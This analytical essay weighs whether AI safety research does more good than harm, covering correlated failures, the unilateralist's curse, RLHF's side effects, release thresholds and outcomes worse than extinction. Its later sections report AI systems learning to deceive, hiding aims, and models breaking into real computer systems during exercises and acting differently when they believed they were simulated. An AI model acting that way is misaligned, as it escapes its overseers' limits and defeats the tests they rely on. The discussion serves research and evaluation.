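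The number of lives at stake doesn't show whether AI safety work has positive expected value. That depends on the odds that the work helps rather than harms, and on how large the harm would be compared with the benefit. Supporters of safety careers sometimes argue that, with so much at stake, unexpected harms would have to be enormous to outweigh even a small cut in extinction risk. This is true in absolute terms, but work that raises extinction risk also does enormous harm. If the odds are 51 to 49 in favour of benefit, the harm needs to be only about 4% larger than the benefit to outweigh it. Another commenter on the post quoted more favourable defaults from a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which a small AI misalignment project has a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is positive. At those odds, the average harm can be up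 to 2.3 times the average benefit before the expected value turns negative.

The expected value of AI safety research is very uncertain. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low figure of 830 years of life per researcher and a median figure of 5 million, about 6,000 times as many. The difference matters a great deal when comparing AI safety with another cause, but it can't show whether the research does more good than harm.

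### Doubts about the future itself

The career estimate also takes for granted that the future is worth saving. If future lives contained more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would be a harm, and work that accidentally raised the risk would do good. (This leaves aside catastrophes worse than extinction.) Suppose there is a 60% chance that a project lowers the risk of extinction and an independent 55% chance that the future would be good on balance. The project does good if both are true or if both are false:

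0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51.

Two mildly favourable judgements together give odds of 51 to 49. If all gains and losses are the same size, the expected value is 2% of the stake, compared with 20% for someone who is sure that the future is good.

*Axiological Cluelessness* extends this doubt to whether the distant future will be good. Forecasts in economics and politics lose most of their accuracy within about ten years, while the usual estimates of the future's value assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. The preprint argues that if people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, they should treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely and equally large, so its expected value is zero. Preventing extinction would then be valuable only for saving the lives of people alive now.

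The preprint applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. About 10^16 years of life are at stake if the future is counted as good, but only 4 × 10^11 if the future is left out. In the second case, the proposal does worse than GiveWell's top charities on five of six estimates. A 50.1% chance that the future is good would be enough to reverse that result on most of the estimates.

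The preprint takes the low threshold to mean that the case for preventing extinction is fairly robust, at least if the future population is very large. But by the same arithmetic, at 49.9% the expected loss from saving a bad future would outweigh the present lives saved many times over. The conclusion is not robust, because it moves from one extreme to the other within a fifth of a percentage point and, as the preprint itself says, nobody can forecast that far ahead.

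Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines a related concern, that the effects of present actions on the far future may be so hard to predict that near-term effects make up most of those actions' expected value, however important the far future is. On this view, an analyst can't simply multiply a change in this century's risk by all the lives that might follow, but also has to estimate how long the change would last.

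Greaves and MacAskill have a partial answer for AI. In some scenarios, a long-lasting civilisation follows whether an AI system takes control or humans keep their influence. Safety work would then change how good that civilisation is, and improving it can be worthwhile even if the future is bad on average. This argument doesn't assume that survival is good, but the work could still make the civilisation worse. Because the civilisation would be just as large and last just as long, the loss could be as large as the gain.

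## What changes when the effects of safety work are correlated?

Multiplying one probability by one stake gives the right answer only if the work is as likely to help when a lot depends on it as when little does. That is often untrue. For example, a technique that does well if alignment is easy may do damage if it is hard. Failures can also be correlated across projects, as can the mistakes of the people who choose them.

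### When the odds depend on the stakes

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard, in which case 100 units are at stake, and an 80% chance that it is easy, in which case only 1 unit is. Project H helps 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 40% of the time if it is easy. Otherwise it does harm of the same size. Its sign probability is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.48,

and its expected value is

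0.20 × 100 × (0.80 − 0.20) + 0.80 × 1 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 12 − 0.16 = +11.84.

Project E helps 30% of the time in the hard case and 60% in the easy one. It has a 54% chance of doing good and an expected value of −7.84.

An analyst who knew only the overall odds would misjudge the expected value of both projects. The average stake is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 1 = 20.8 units. The shortcut figures in the table are this average multiplied by each project's lead, which is its probability of good minus its probability of harm.

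| Project | Helps if hard | Helps if easy | Sign probability | Average stake × lead | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 40% | 48% | −0.8 | +11.8 |
| E | 30% | 60% | 54% | +1.7 | −7.8 |

The shortcut fails because its two factors describe different cases. The easy case gets 80% of the weight in the sign probability, but the hard case supplies 20 of the 20.8 units in the average stake. The missing term is the covariance, which measures how far the stake and the lead rise and fall together:

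expected value = average stake × average lead + covariance of stake and lead.

The covariance is about +12.7 for project H and −9.5 for project E. An analyst can get the same result by weighting the chance of helping in each case by the stakes in that case. The hard case then gets 96% of the weight, and the overall chance of helping becomes 78% for H and 31% for E. These weighted chances are the ones to use with the average stake of 20.8.

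Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives a reason to think real alignment work has this structure. In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for alignment, humanity will probably survive anyway. So people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly prepare for cases where trial and error fails. It might fail because AI suddenly becomes much more capable, because a system hides its aims, or because the damage takes decades to show, as it did with leaded petrol.

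Wentworth mainly criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He compares it to paying software developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting others. If RLHF likewise fixes some problems and hides the rest, it resembles project E, which usually helps but does harm when the stakes are highest. Wentworth argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often RLHF hides a problem.

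The argument also establishes only that the stakes are highest in the hard case. Work aimed at that case may still not help. If no test can reveal a failure in time, researchers get little feedback, and their chance of helping may be close to 50%. If project H's chance of helping in the hard case is 51% instead of 80%, its expected value falls from +11.84 to +0.24. The easy case can also have high stakes, since people could use an obedient AI to seize power.

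The boundary between the cases may be less sharp than Wentworth suggests. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and move by careful steps to one that is fully corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Its author still thinks an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence would probably fail.

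### When projects help or harm together

If a funder supports 1,000 projects, each with a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 45% chance of doing 1 unit of harm, then each project has an expected value of +0.1 and all of them together have an expected value of +100. Correlation between the projects' effects doesn't change that total, because expected values add up whether or not the effects are independent.

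The chance that the total is positive is another matter. If every pair of n projects has the correlation ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always turn out the same way), then

variance of the total = n × variance of one project × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 projects, even a small ρ gets multiplied by 999.

| Correlation between projects | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total is positive |
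|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | 31 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | +100 | 104 | 83% |
| 0.1 | +100 | 316 | 62% |
| 1 | +100 | 995 | 55% |

If the correlation between projects' effects is 0.1, even a million projects would have only a 62% chance of doing more good than harm in total. The correlation therefore almost entirely determines how much better the whole field's odds are than one person's.

The 83% and 62% figures assume that the total effect follows a bell curve, but a single shared cause can make net benefit less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that safety work seriously speeds up AI development. Each project has a 39% chance of helping if it does and a 71% chance if it doesn't, which averages 55%. The correlation between projects is again about 0.1. The 1,000 projects together do about 220 units of net harm if safety work speeds up development and 420 units of net good if it doesn't. The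 field therefore has only a 50% chance of being net positive, even though each project has a 55% chance of helping.

This funder would benefit far more from finding out whether safety work speeds up AI than from evaluating another hundred projects one by one. The expected total is still +100, and whether the wider spread of possible totals should count against the field depends on how one treats risk.

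### When effects don't add up

Correlation leaves the expected total unchanged only if each project's effect doesn't depend on the others. That isn't true of many safety measures, which are meant to back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

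Even a slight correlation removes most of the protection. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, the chance of disaster is at least 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if the techniques failed independently.

To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai checked seven of them against seven general conditions that might make them fail. They found that three share almost all of their weaknesses. One is RLHF. Another replaces the human ratings with those of an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their count, all three may fail if:

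- AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond the human level,
- models learn to deceive early in training,
- narrow retraining makes a model misbehave broadly,
- checking a task is no easier than doing it, or
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

These three methods are also relatively inexpensive because they fit the way companies already train their models. That fit is largely why they share so many weaknesses. A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness these two clearly share is dangerous generalisation. However, nobody has shown that they work together in a leading model. Dung and Mai also call their analysis exploratory, and two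 techniques that may fail under the same conditions won't necessarily both fail when those conditions occur.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique whose weaknesses differ from those of existing ones, even if it is less reliable. Suppose the existing safeguards fail 10% of the time. A new technique that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing ones also fail, cuts the risk of disaster to 5%. One that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons cuts the risk to 3%, though it looks much worse when judged alone.

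Correlation can also be an advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky discusses ten AI companies with similar models and a state that wants to steal one. Good security at a few of them achieves little, because the state will target another. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping its model safe, the chance that all ten do is 35%. If all ten depend on a single security measure with a 90% chance of working, the chance is 90%. Karnofsky points out that sabotage is different, because three companies with trustworthy models are much better than none, even if the other seven have been compromised. So whether correlation helps depends on whether safety requires every company to succeed or only one.

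### One approval out of ten

Mistakes in judgement matter most when any one person can decide for everyone. Imagine that ten research groups have each found the same way to strip the safeguards from AI models. Publishing the method might help developers fix the weakness, or it might help criminals exploit it before developers can. All ten groups want what is best for the world, and each estimates separately whether publishing would do more good than harm. The method becomes public if even one group decides to publish it.

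Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that groups in this position act too often. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative here, and let F(x) be the probability that a judge's error is below x. The chance that at least one of N independent judges approves is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If the judges' errors follow a bell curve and the true value of publishing is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, each judge has a 16% chance of approving. With four judges, the chance that at least one approves is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic of ten estimates is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, so it will usually be positive even though the true value is −1.

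Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The group that publishes will sincerely report that publishing is net positive in expectation, but its estimate is a poor guide because only the optimists act. The same estimate deserves more trust if the other groups also favoured publishing, or if no other group could have published.

The 82% figure holds only if the ten judges err independently. People in AI safety read many of the same arguments, so they probably share some errors. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one judge approves the bad project falls to about 54%. If all ten make the same error, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single judge. Shared errors also make majority voting, the best remedy, less effective. With five independent judges, at least one approves the bad project 58% of the time, but a majority does so only 3% of the time. If the five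 always make the same mistake, a majority vote is no better than asking one of them.

When judges can't vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should require a higher estimate before acting. In their example, true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two judges, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above 1.

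*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, extends this reasoning by noting that a judge's decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided not to act. A rational judge should therefore estimate what the project is worth given that nobody else wants it, which is usually less than it first seemed. But if everyone reasons this way and decides not to act, their inaction is no evidence against the project, and the judge should return to the original estimate. The solution is for each judge to act with a certain probability.

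Suppose 15 judges are each right 75% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally likely and equally important. A judge who thinks the project is good should then act only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this lowers the chance that someone carries out a bad project from 99% to about 43%, but leaves an 18% chance that nobody carries out a good one. A majority vote would get either kind of project wrong less than 2% of the time, so the judges do far better by talking to each other than by each reasoning alone.

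Doing nothing can also be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same, with the sign reversed, when any one person can block a project. If ten independent judges each have a veto over a project that is good by one standard deviation, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will use it.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that dissidents have often done a lot of good against the wishes of their peers. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent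 action.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. In his view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such protection is missing. He names future AI as an example of all three.

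The curse applies only to the part of AI safety work that other groups can't undo, such as publishing a dangerous method or releasing a powerful model for anyone to download. One more study of how models work internally doesn't commit other groups to anything.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

People who reason in the same way tend to make the same choices, so some think a person should choose as if for all of them. Karnofsky describes this idea as "non-causal decision theory", in which I ask what would happen if everyone like me acted as I do, instead of what will happen if I act. He considers this a good way to think about littering.

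If the effects of safety work simply add up, correlation doesn't change whether the work has positive expected value. A thousand people who each do 0.1 units of good in expectation do 100 units together in expectation, so the expected value is positive for each person and for the group. Correlation matters when the effect of one person's choice depends on how many others make the same choice, as it might in a race between AI companies.

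Suppose a cautious company would make the world 10 units worse by leaving the race alone, since it would lose its influence over the others. If all the companies left, the world would be 100 units better off. Managers who take the other companies' plans as fixed, and expect them to continue, will conclude that leaving costs 10 units. But if they think that their own decision to leave would make it likelier, with probability c, that all the others are reaching the same decision, the expected value of leaving is

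100c − 10(1 − c).

This is positive when c exceeds 10/(10 + 100), or about 9%. If a general halt were worth 1,000 units, 1% would be enough. So the companies don't need to be very similar for the argument to work if the gain from stopping together is large.

Karnofsky replies that c is close to zero. He says many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted to see a competitor leave. He sees "no correlation, or very little correlation" between his decision to leave the race and theirs. He compares staying in the race to fighting back against tigers in the wilderness, which doesn't betray a partner. One determined company is enough to prevent a general halt, no matter how similar the cautious ones are to each other.

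A defender of correlated choice could answer that the racers would stop if they were better informed, and that cautious people should follow the policy everyone would then adopt. But the actual racers would keep racing, so cautious people would be matching the choices of hypothetical people. The correlated group more naturally includes only people whose reasoning really is similar, and Karnofsky thinks the result would be bad on balance even if all of them left the industry.

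This reply refutes the claim that racing is wrong in principle, but it depends on other people's intentions. If enough of the leading developers would rather slow down together, c could easily be above 9%, and the same reasoning would favour a joint halt. Karnofsky gave his estimate in July 2025, and intentions could have changed since then.

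## Which benefits and harms of alignment research are large enough to decide its expected value?

Alignment research does good mainly by giving developers methods that make dangerous AI systems safer. It can do harm in many more ways. For an ordinary project, the harm from speeding up AI development, a common worry, is probably small compared with the benefit. The harms that could outweigh the benefit come mostly from research that succeeds or nearly succeeds. For example, a developer may release a risky system that it would otherwise have held back, or an AI may end up with goals that are almost right and cause great suffering.

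### Methods that make systems safer

The benefit of a new method depends on how far it would cut the risk, how likely developers are to use it, and how likely it is that nobody else would have found it in time. Suppose a method would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, there is a 20% chance that developers adopt it, and there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have supplied it. The expected reduction in risk is

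0.01 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0006,

or about one chance in 1,700 of preventing a catastrophe.

Some of the best recent evidence on how well such methods work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents do the research. The study covered ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents saw the model's scores on three to five safety tests and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

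According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Their best methods also raised scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it uses the best of more than 150 attempts for them, but an average for people who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

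Developers may still not adopt a method that makes their product worse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects trade-offs between safety and performance and recommends measuring them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. For each of the ten failures, the best method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. None of these drops was statistically clear on its own, but all ten were in the same direction.

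The study is also evidence about whether somebody else would have found the method. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, excluding training hardware. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). If a company can fix a measurable failure this cheaply, a person who works on the same failure adds little, however well the fix works.

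The larger benefits for human researchers therefore probably come from working on failures that nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such failures. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

### How much does safety work speed up AI?

Safety work has a *capabilities externality* when it unintentionally helps make AI more powerful or bring it sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives truthfulness as an example, since a model that answers more truthfully is also more capable. They advised safety researchers to report such side effects and, where possible, avoid them.

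In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This component accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety test, which compares how the two rank the models. Each safety test is scored so that higher means safer.

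| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33% |
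| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four safety tests are therefore hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. A company could train a larger model, report higher scores on these four tests and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

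These correlations show that more capable models get better scores on some safety tests, not that safety research makes AI more capable. The scores would improve without any safety research, so a high correlation is mainly a reason to suspect that work aimed at the test makes no difference. Sycophancy is a more promising target, because it got worse as models became more capable. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed.

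### The dispute over human feedback

People in AI safety have argued most about the side effects of RLHF, which trains models using human ratings. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, partly because he wanted to study the harder problems that would remain once a basic method worked. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

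Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He thought RLHF had added little to companies' profits so far, because training a model on written examples of good answers works nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF eventually anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

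One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to the chat format, easy access and a stronger underlying model. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. But that comparison relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

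Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on their disagreement. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that an increase of this size would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had an overall effect of one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as average AI investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to three to ten. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

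The harm from losing a few weeks of safety research depends on which weeks researchers lose. Christiano argued that ChatGPT's earlier arrival mostly took away time when few people were working to reduce the risk. That is right if ChatGPT also made public concern and safety funding arrive earlier. If they would have grown just as early without it, the lost weeks come just before dangerous systems arrive, when many more people are working on safety and a week is worth much more.

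Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research makes a difference by making things happen sooner, and that the harm of an earlier product has to be compared with the benefit of starting earlier on the remaining problems. He granted that there would be a powerful argument against RLHF if the whole approach to alignment were unworkable, largely because most of the benefits wouldn't exist. He still considered the work valuable overall.

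### When "no effect" matters more than "net bad"

Christiano argues more generally that once people are making a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually far more important than the chance that it is net bad. He thinks people who worry about side effects often greatly overestimate them, because changing the world a lot usually takes deliberate effort. He adds that he isn't trying to advance AI, and that even if he worked on it full-time, he would contribute only a small share of that effort. He contributes a much larger share of the work that would suffer if AI advanced faster.

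With invented numbers, suppose 50,000 people advance AI capabilities and 500 work on alignment. One average alignment researcher then supplies 1/500 of alignment progress. If the researcher's side effects are a tenth of what a capabilities worker contributes, they supply 1/500,000 of capabilities progress. Let A be the value of all alignment research and C the harm done by all the work that brings AI sooner. The researcher's expected value is

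A/500 − C/500,000,

which is negative only if C is more than 1,000 times A. If A and C are equal, the side effects cancel 0.1% of the benefit. A rise from 50% to 75% in the chance that the research is useless would cancel half of it.

The argument is weaker for unusual people. One reader replied that if safety researchers understand something about AI that the rest of the field has missed, a few of them may contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group. Christiano's own estimate of a 0.3% speed-up illustrates this, since it is 150 times what one of the 50,000 people in the example contributes. But he probably also contributed far more than 0.3% of alignment progress in those years, when the field was tiny.

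Christiano's argument also depends on alignment research achieving something. He accepts this, and adds that if the research achieved little, that would be a more important reason for him to stop than its side effects. His argument is compatible with Karnofsky's near-even odds. Christiano thinks that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, because small disturbances spread unpredictably. But he doubts that the harms people can foresee are large enough to change the decision.

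Schmied lists several ways safety work could backfire that this argument doesn't cover. Safety concerns contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the founders of a leading AI company account for more than a small part of capabilities progress. Activism can polarise people against the cause, and bad regulation can make things worse. Christiano makes an exception for work that seeks political power or undermines other people's plans, so he might well agree with Schmied about some of these.

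Two of Schmied's other routes to harm concern technical work. Efforts to control AI systems might make them hostile to the people who control them, and if AI systems can suffer, controlling them might harm them directly. Neither depends on safety researchers being scarce.

A long list of possible harms can still add up to a small total. Ten harms that each cancel 1% of the benefit together cancel 10% of it, while a single harm as large as the benefit cancels all of it. Christiano once listed ways his own research might turn out to have been net bad, roughly in order of plausibility. He put crowding out better researchers first, persuading people of false conclusions second, and speeding up dangerous AI last.

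### Safer systems that developers release sooner

Making an AI system safer can increase the risk to society if the developer releases it as a result. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that a *risk threshold* is the level above which risk is too high. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 10% risk of catastrophe and holds back a new system because its risk is 15%. Society then faces no risk from that system. If alignment research lowers the system's risk to 8%, the developer releases it, and the risk to society rises from 0 to 8%.

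| Risk before the research | Risk after | What the developer does | Change in society's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12% | Holds back either way | 0 |
| 15% | 8% | Releases only because of the research | +8 points |
| 15% | 0.1% | Releases only because of the research | +0.1 points |
| 9% | 5% | Releases either way | −4 points |

The harm arises because the developer's risk threshold is too high for everyone else. A company keeps much of the profit from a release but bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. For society, releasing the system at 8% risk is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed 8% of the value a catastrophe would destroy. At 0.1%, the same benefits would probably justify the risk.

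The result reverses if a rival would otherwise release an equally dangerous system and the developer's safer one takes its place, because the research then cuts the risk from 15% to 8%. If the rival might not release its system, the research lowers the total risk when the chance of that release is above 8/15, or about 53%. Rivals may well be reckless enough to release such a system. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even where their private risk could reach 90%.

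But the research can still do harm if the rival releases its system whatever the developer does. If the rival ignores the new method and the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.92 × 0.85 = 21.8%,

compared with 15% for the rival's system alone. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* suggests that reckless companies may reject even convincing safety research because it would cost them money. If the rival does use the method, two independent systems at 8% each give a total risk of 15.4%, which is no improvement. The research then helps only if the two systems tend to fail in the same circumstances, or if one release makes the other unnecessary.

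The result can also reverse if the developer would have held the system back only temporarily. If its own staff would have reduced the risk to 10% two years later, outside research that reduces it to 8% now lowers the final risk by 2 percentage points. Society also gets the system two years earlier, which brings its benefits sooner but leaves less time to prepare.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* applies similar reasoning to a whole industry. In its scenario, a breakthrough lets developers align many but not all AI systems with little loss of performance, and everyone learns of it. Developers may respond by taking more risks elsewhere. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough, and people also have to think about how to deploy and govern its results.

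### False reassurance

A developer can also release a dangerous system because it trusts a safety test too much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a test catches 70% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The chance that the model is dangerous and still passes is 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. The test therefore lowers the risk of releasing a dangerous model from 20% to 6% if the developer would otherwise have released it untested, but raises that risk from 0 to 6% if the developer would otherwise have held it back.

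If the test actually catches only 30% of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous and passes is 14%. A company with a 10% threshold that knew this would not release even a model that passed, because about 15% of the models that pass would be dangerous. A company that still believed the 70% figure would estimate that share at 7% and release the model. Overconfidence in the test can therefore do far more damage than the test's known weaknesses.

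Recent evidence suggests this danger is real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic said it had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. In simulated reruns of one incident, the worst model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

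The same assessment contains evidence that alignment research helps. Two newer models took such actions about 30% of the time, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced one of the faults behind the incidents, a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic was cautious about these results, partly because before doing harm, the newer models always said they believed they were in a simulation, which was true in the reruns. So the methods seem to improve behaviour, but a developer can't safely infer from good test results that a model will behave well in the real world.

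### Crowding out a better approach

Karnofsky gives the example of a technique that draws people away from an approach that would have worked. The harm looks enormous in hindsight but is much smaller in expectation, because nobody knows beforehand which approach would have worked. If a new approach has a 4% chance of preventing a catastrophe and displaces one with a 5% chance, the switch lowers the chance of preventing the catastrophe by 1 percentage point.

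Often the new approach adds to the old one without replacing it. If d is the chance that it displaces the old one, and we ignore the small chance that both would work, its net effect is

4% − d × 5%,

which is positive unless d is above 80%. To do net harm, a project usually has to displace something considerably better than itself. That could happen when a famous researcher backs a weak idea, or when a company stops looking for a deeper solution because a superficial one is good enough to sell.

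Automated research might make this problem worse. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy used the same published technique, and 95% of those against power-seeking relied on one family of methods. When the researchers made the agents look for more novel ideas, what they came up with did much better than the usual method in audits of power-seeking, but worse in audits of sycophancy. So the popular approach isn't always the best, although this test covered only two failures.

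### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

A reliable way of making AI follow its operators' goals also works for operators who want to seize power. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and an obedient AI could make many of them unnecessary. Plotters, like everyone else, would have reason to fear an unreliable AI.

Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points. In a fifth of the cases it prevents, a small group takes power instead, which adds 0.4 points to the chance of a human takeover. Some groups also attempt a takeover only because obedient AI is available, which adds another 0.5 points. If both kinds of takeover are equally bad, the net benefit is 2 − (0.4 + 0.5) = 1.1 points. The research does more harm than good if a human takeover is more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, times as bad as an AI takeover.

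Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. Karnofsky thinks a human ruler might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose, and someone who agrees could easily put the ratio above 2.2. But researchers can reduce this harm by making AI refuse to help with a seizure of power. Tests of obedience alone don't show whether they have succeeded, and none of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study is specifically about helping an operator seize power.

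### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some possible outcomes are worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering on an astronomical scale is about as probable as extinction and comparable in severity. AI far more capable than people could cause such suffering or help prevent it.

Tomasik's essay on near misses, on his website Reducing Suffering, gives a reason why alignment research might make this outcome more likely. An AI with goals unrelated to human values might kill everyone but would have little reason to create beings that suffer. An AI whose goals are almost right would care about conscious beings, and a small mistake could make it treat them terribly. For instance, a programmer's error might turn an instruction to minimise suffering into one to maximise it.

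Put the value of a good future at +100, extinction at 0 and a near miss at −1,000. Suppose research makes extinction 10 percentage points less likely, of which 9 points go to the good future and 1 to the near miss. The change in expected value is

0.09 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −1.

The research is nine times as likely to produce the good future as the near miss, yet it is slightly harmful on average. But if a near miss would happen without the research, shifting 10 percentage points of probability from the near miss to the good future is worth 0.10 × 1,100 = +110. Tomasik therefore suggests a "Laffer-type curve", in which suffering might rise with the first advances in alignment and fall with later ones, just as tax revenue on the economists' Laffer curve rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

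So whether research helps depends on how well aligned AI would be without it. This was the main point at issue in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021), a forum discussion of risks of astronomical suffering. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who declared a conflict of interest, compared alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is a good future, other parts of the board include terrible ones, and a dart that misses the board brings neither happiness nor suffering. Better aim does harm if people would otherwise miss the board. Byrnes thinks they will hit the board anyway, because every developer wants AI to do roughly what it is told and will try the obvious methods. In that case, careful research mostly moves darts towards the bullseye.

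Byrnes acknowledged that his view depends on the kind of AI he expects, and that other designs might fail in more random ways. MichaelStJules doubted that closer alignment helps even when an AI already shares some human values, because an AI that shares more of them may want to create far more conscious beings and may get into conflicts with others who threaten those beings. The value of full alignment is also uncertain. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI aligned with society's present values could lock in society's indifference to suffering.

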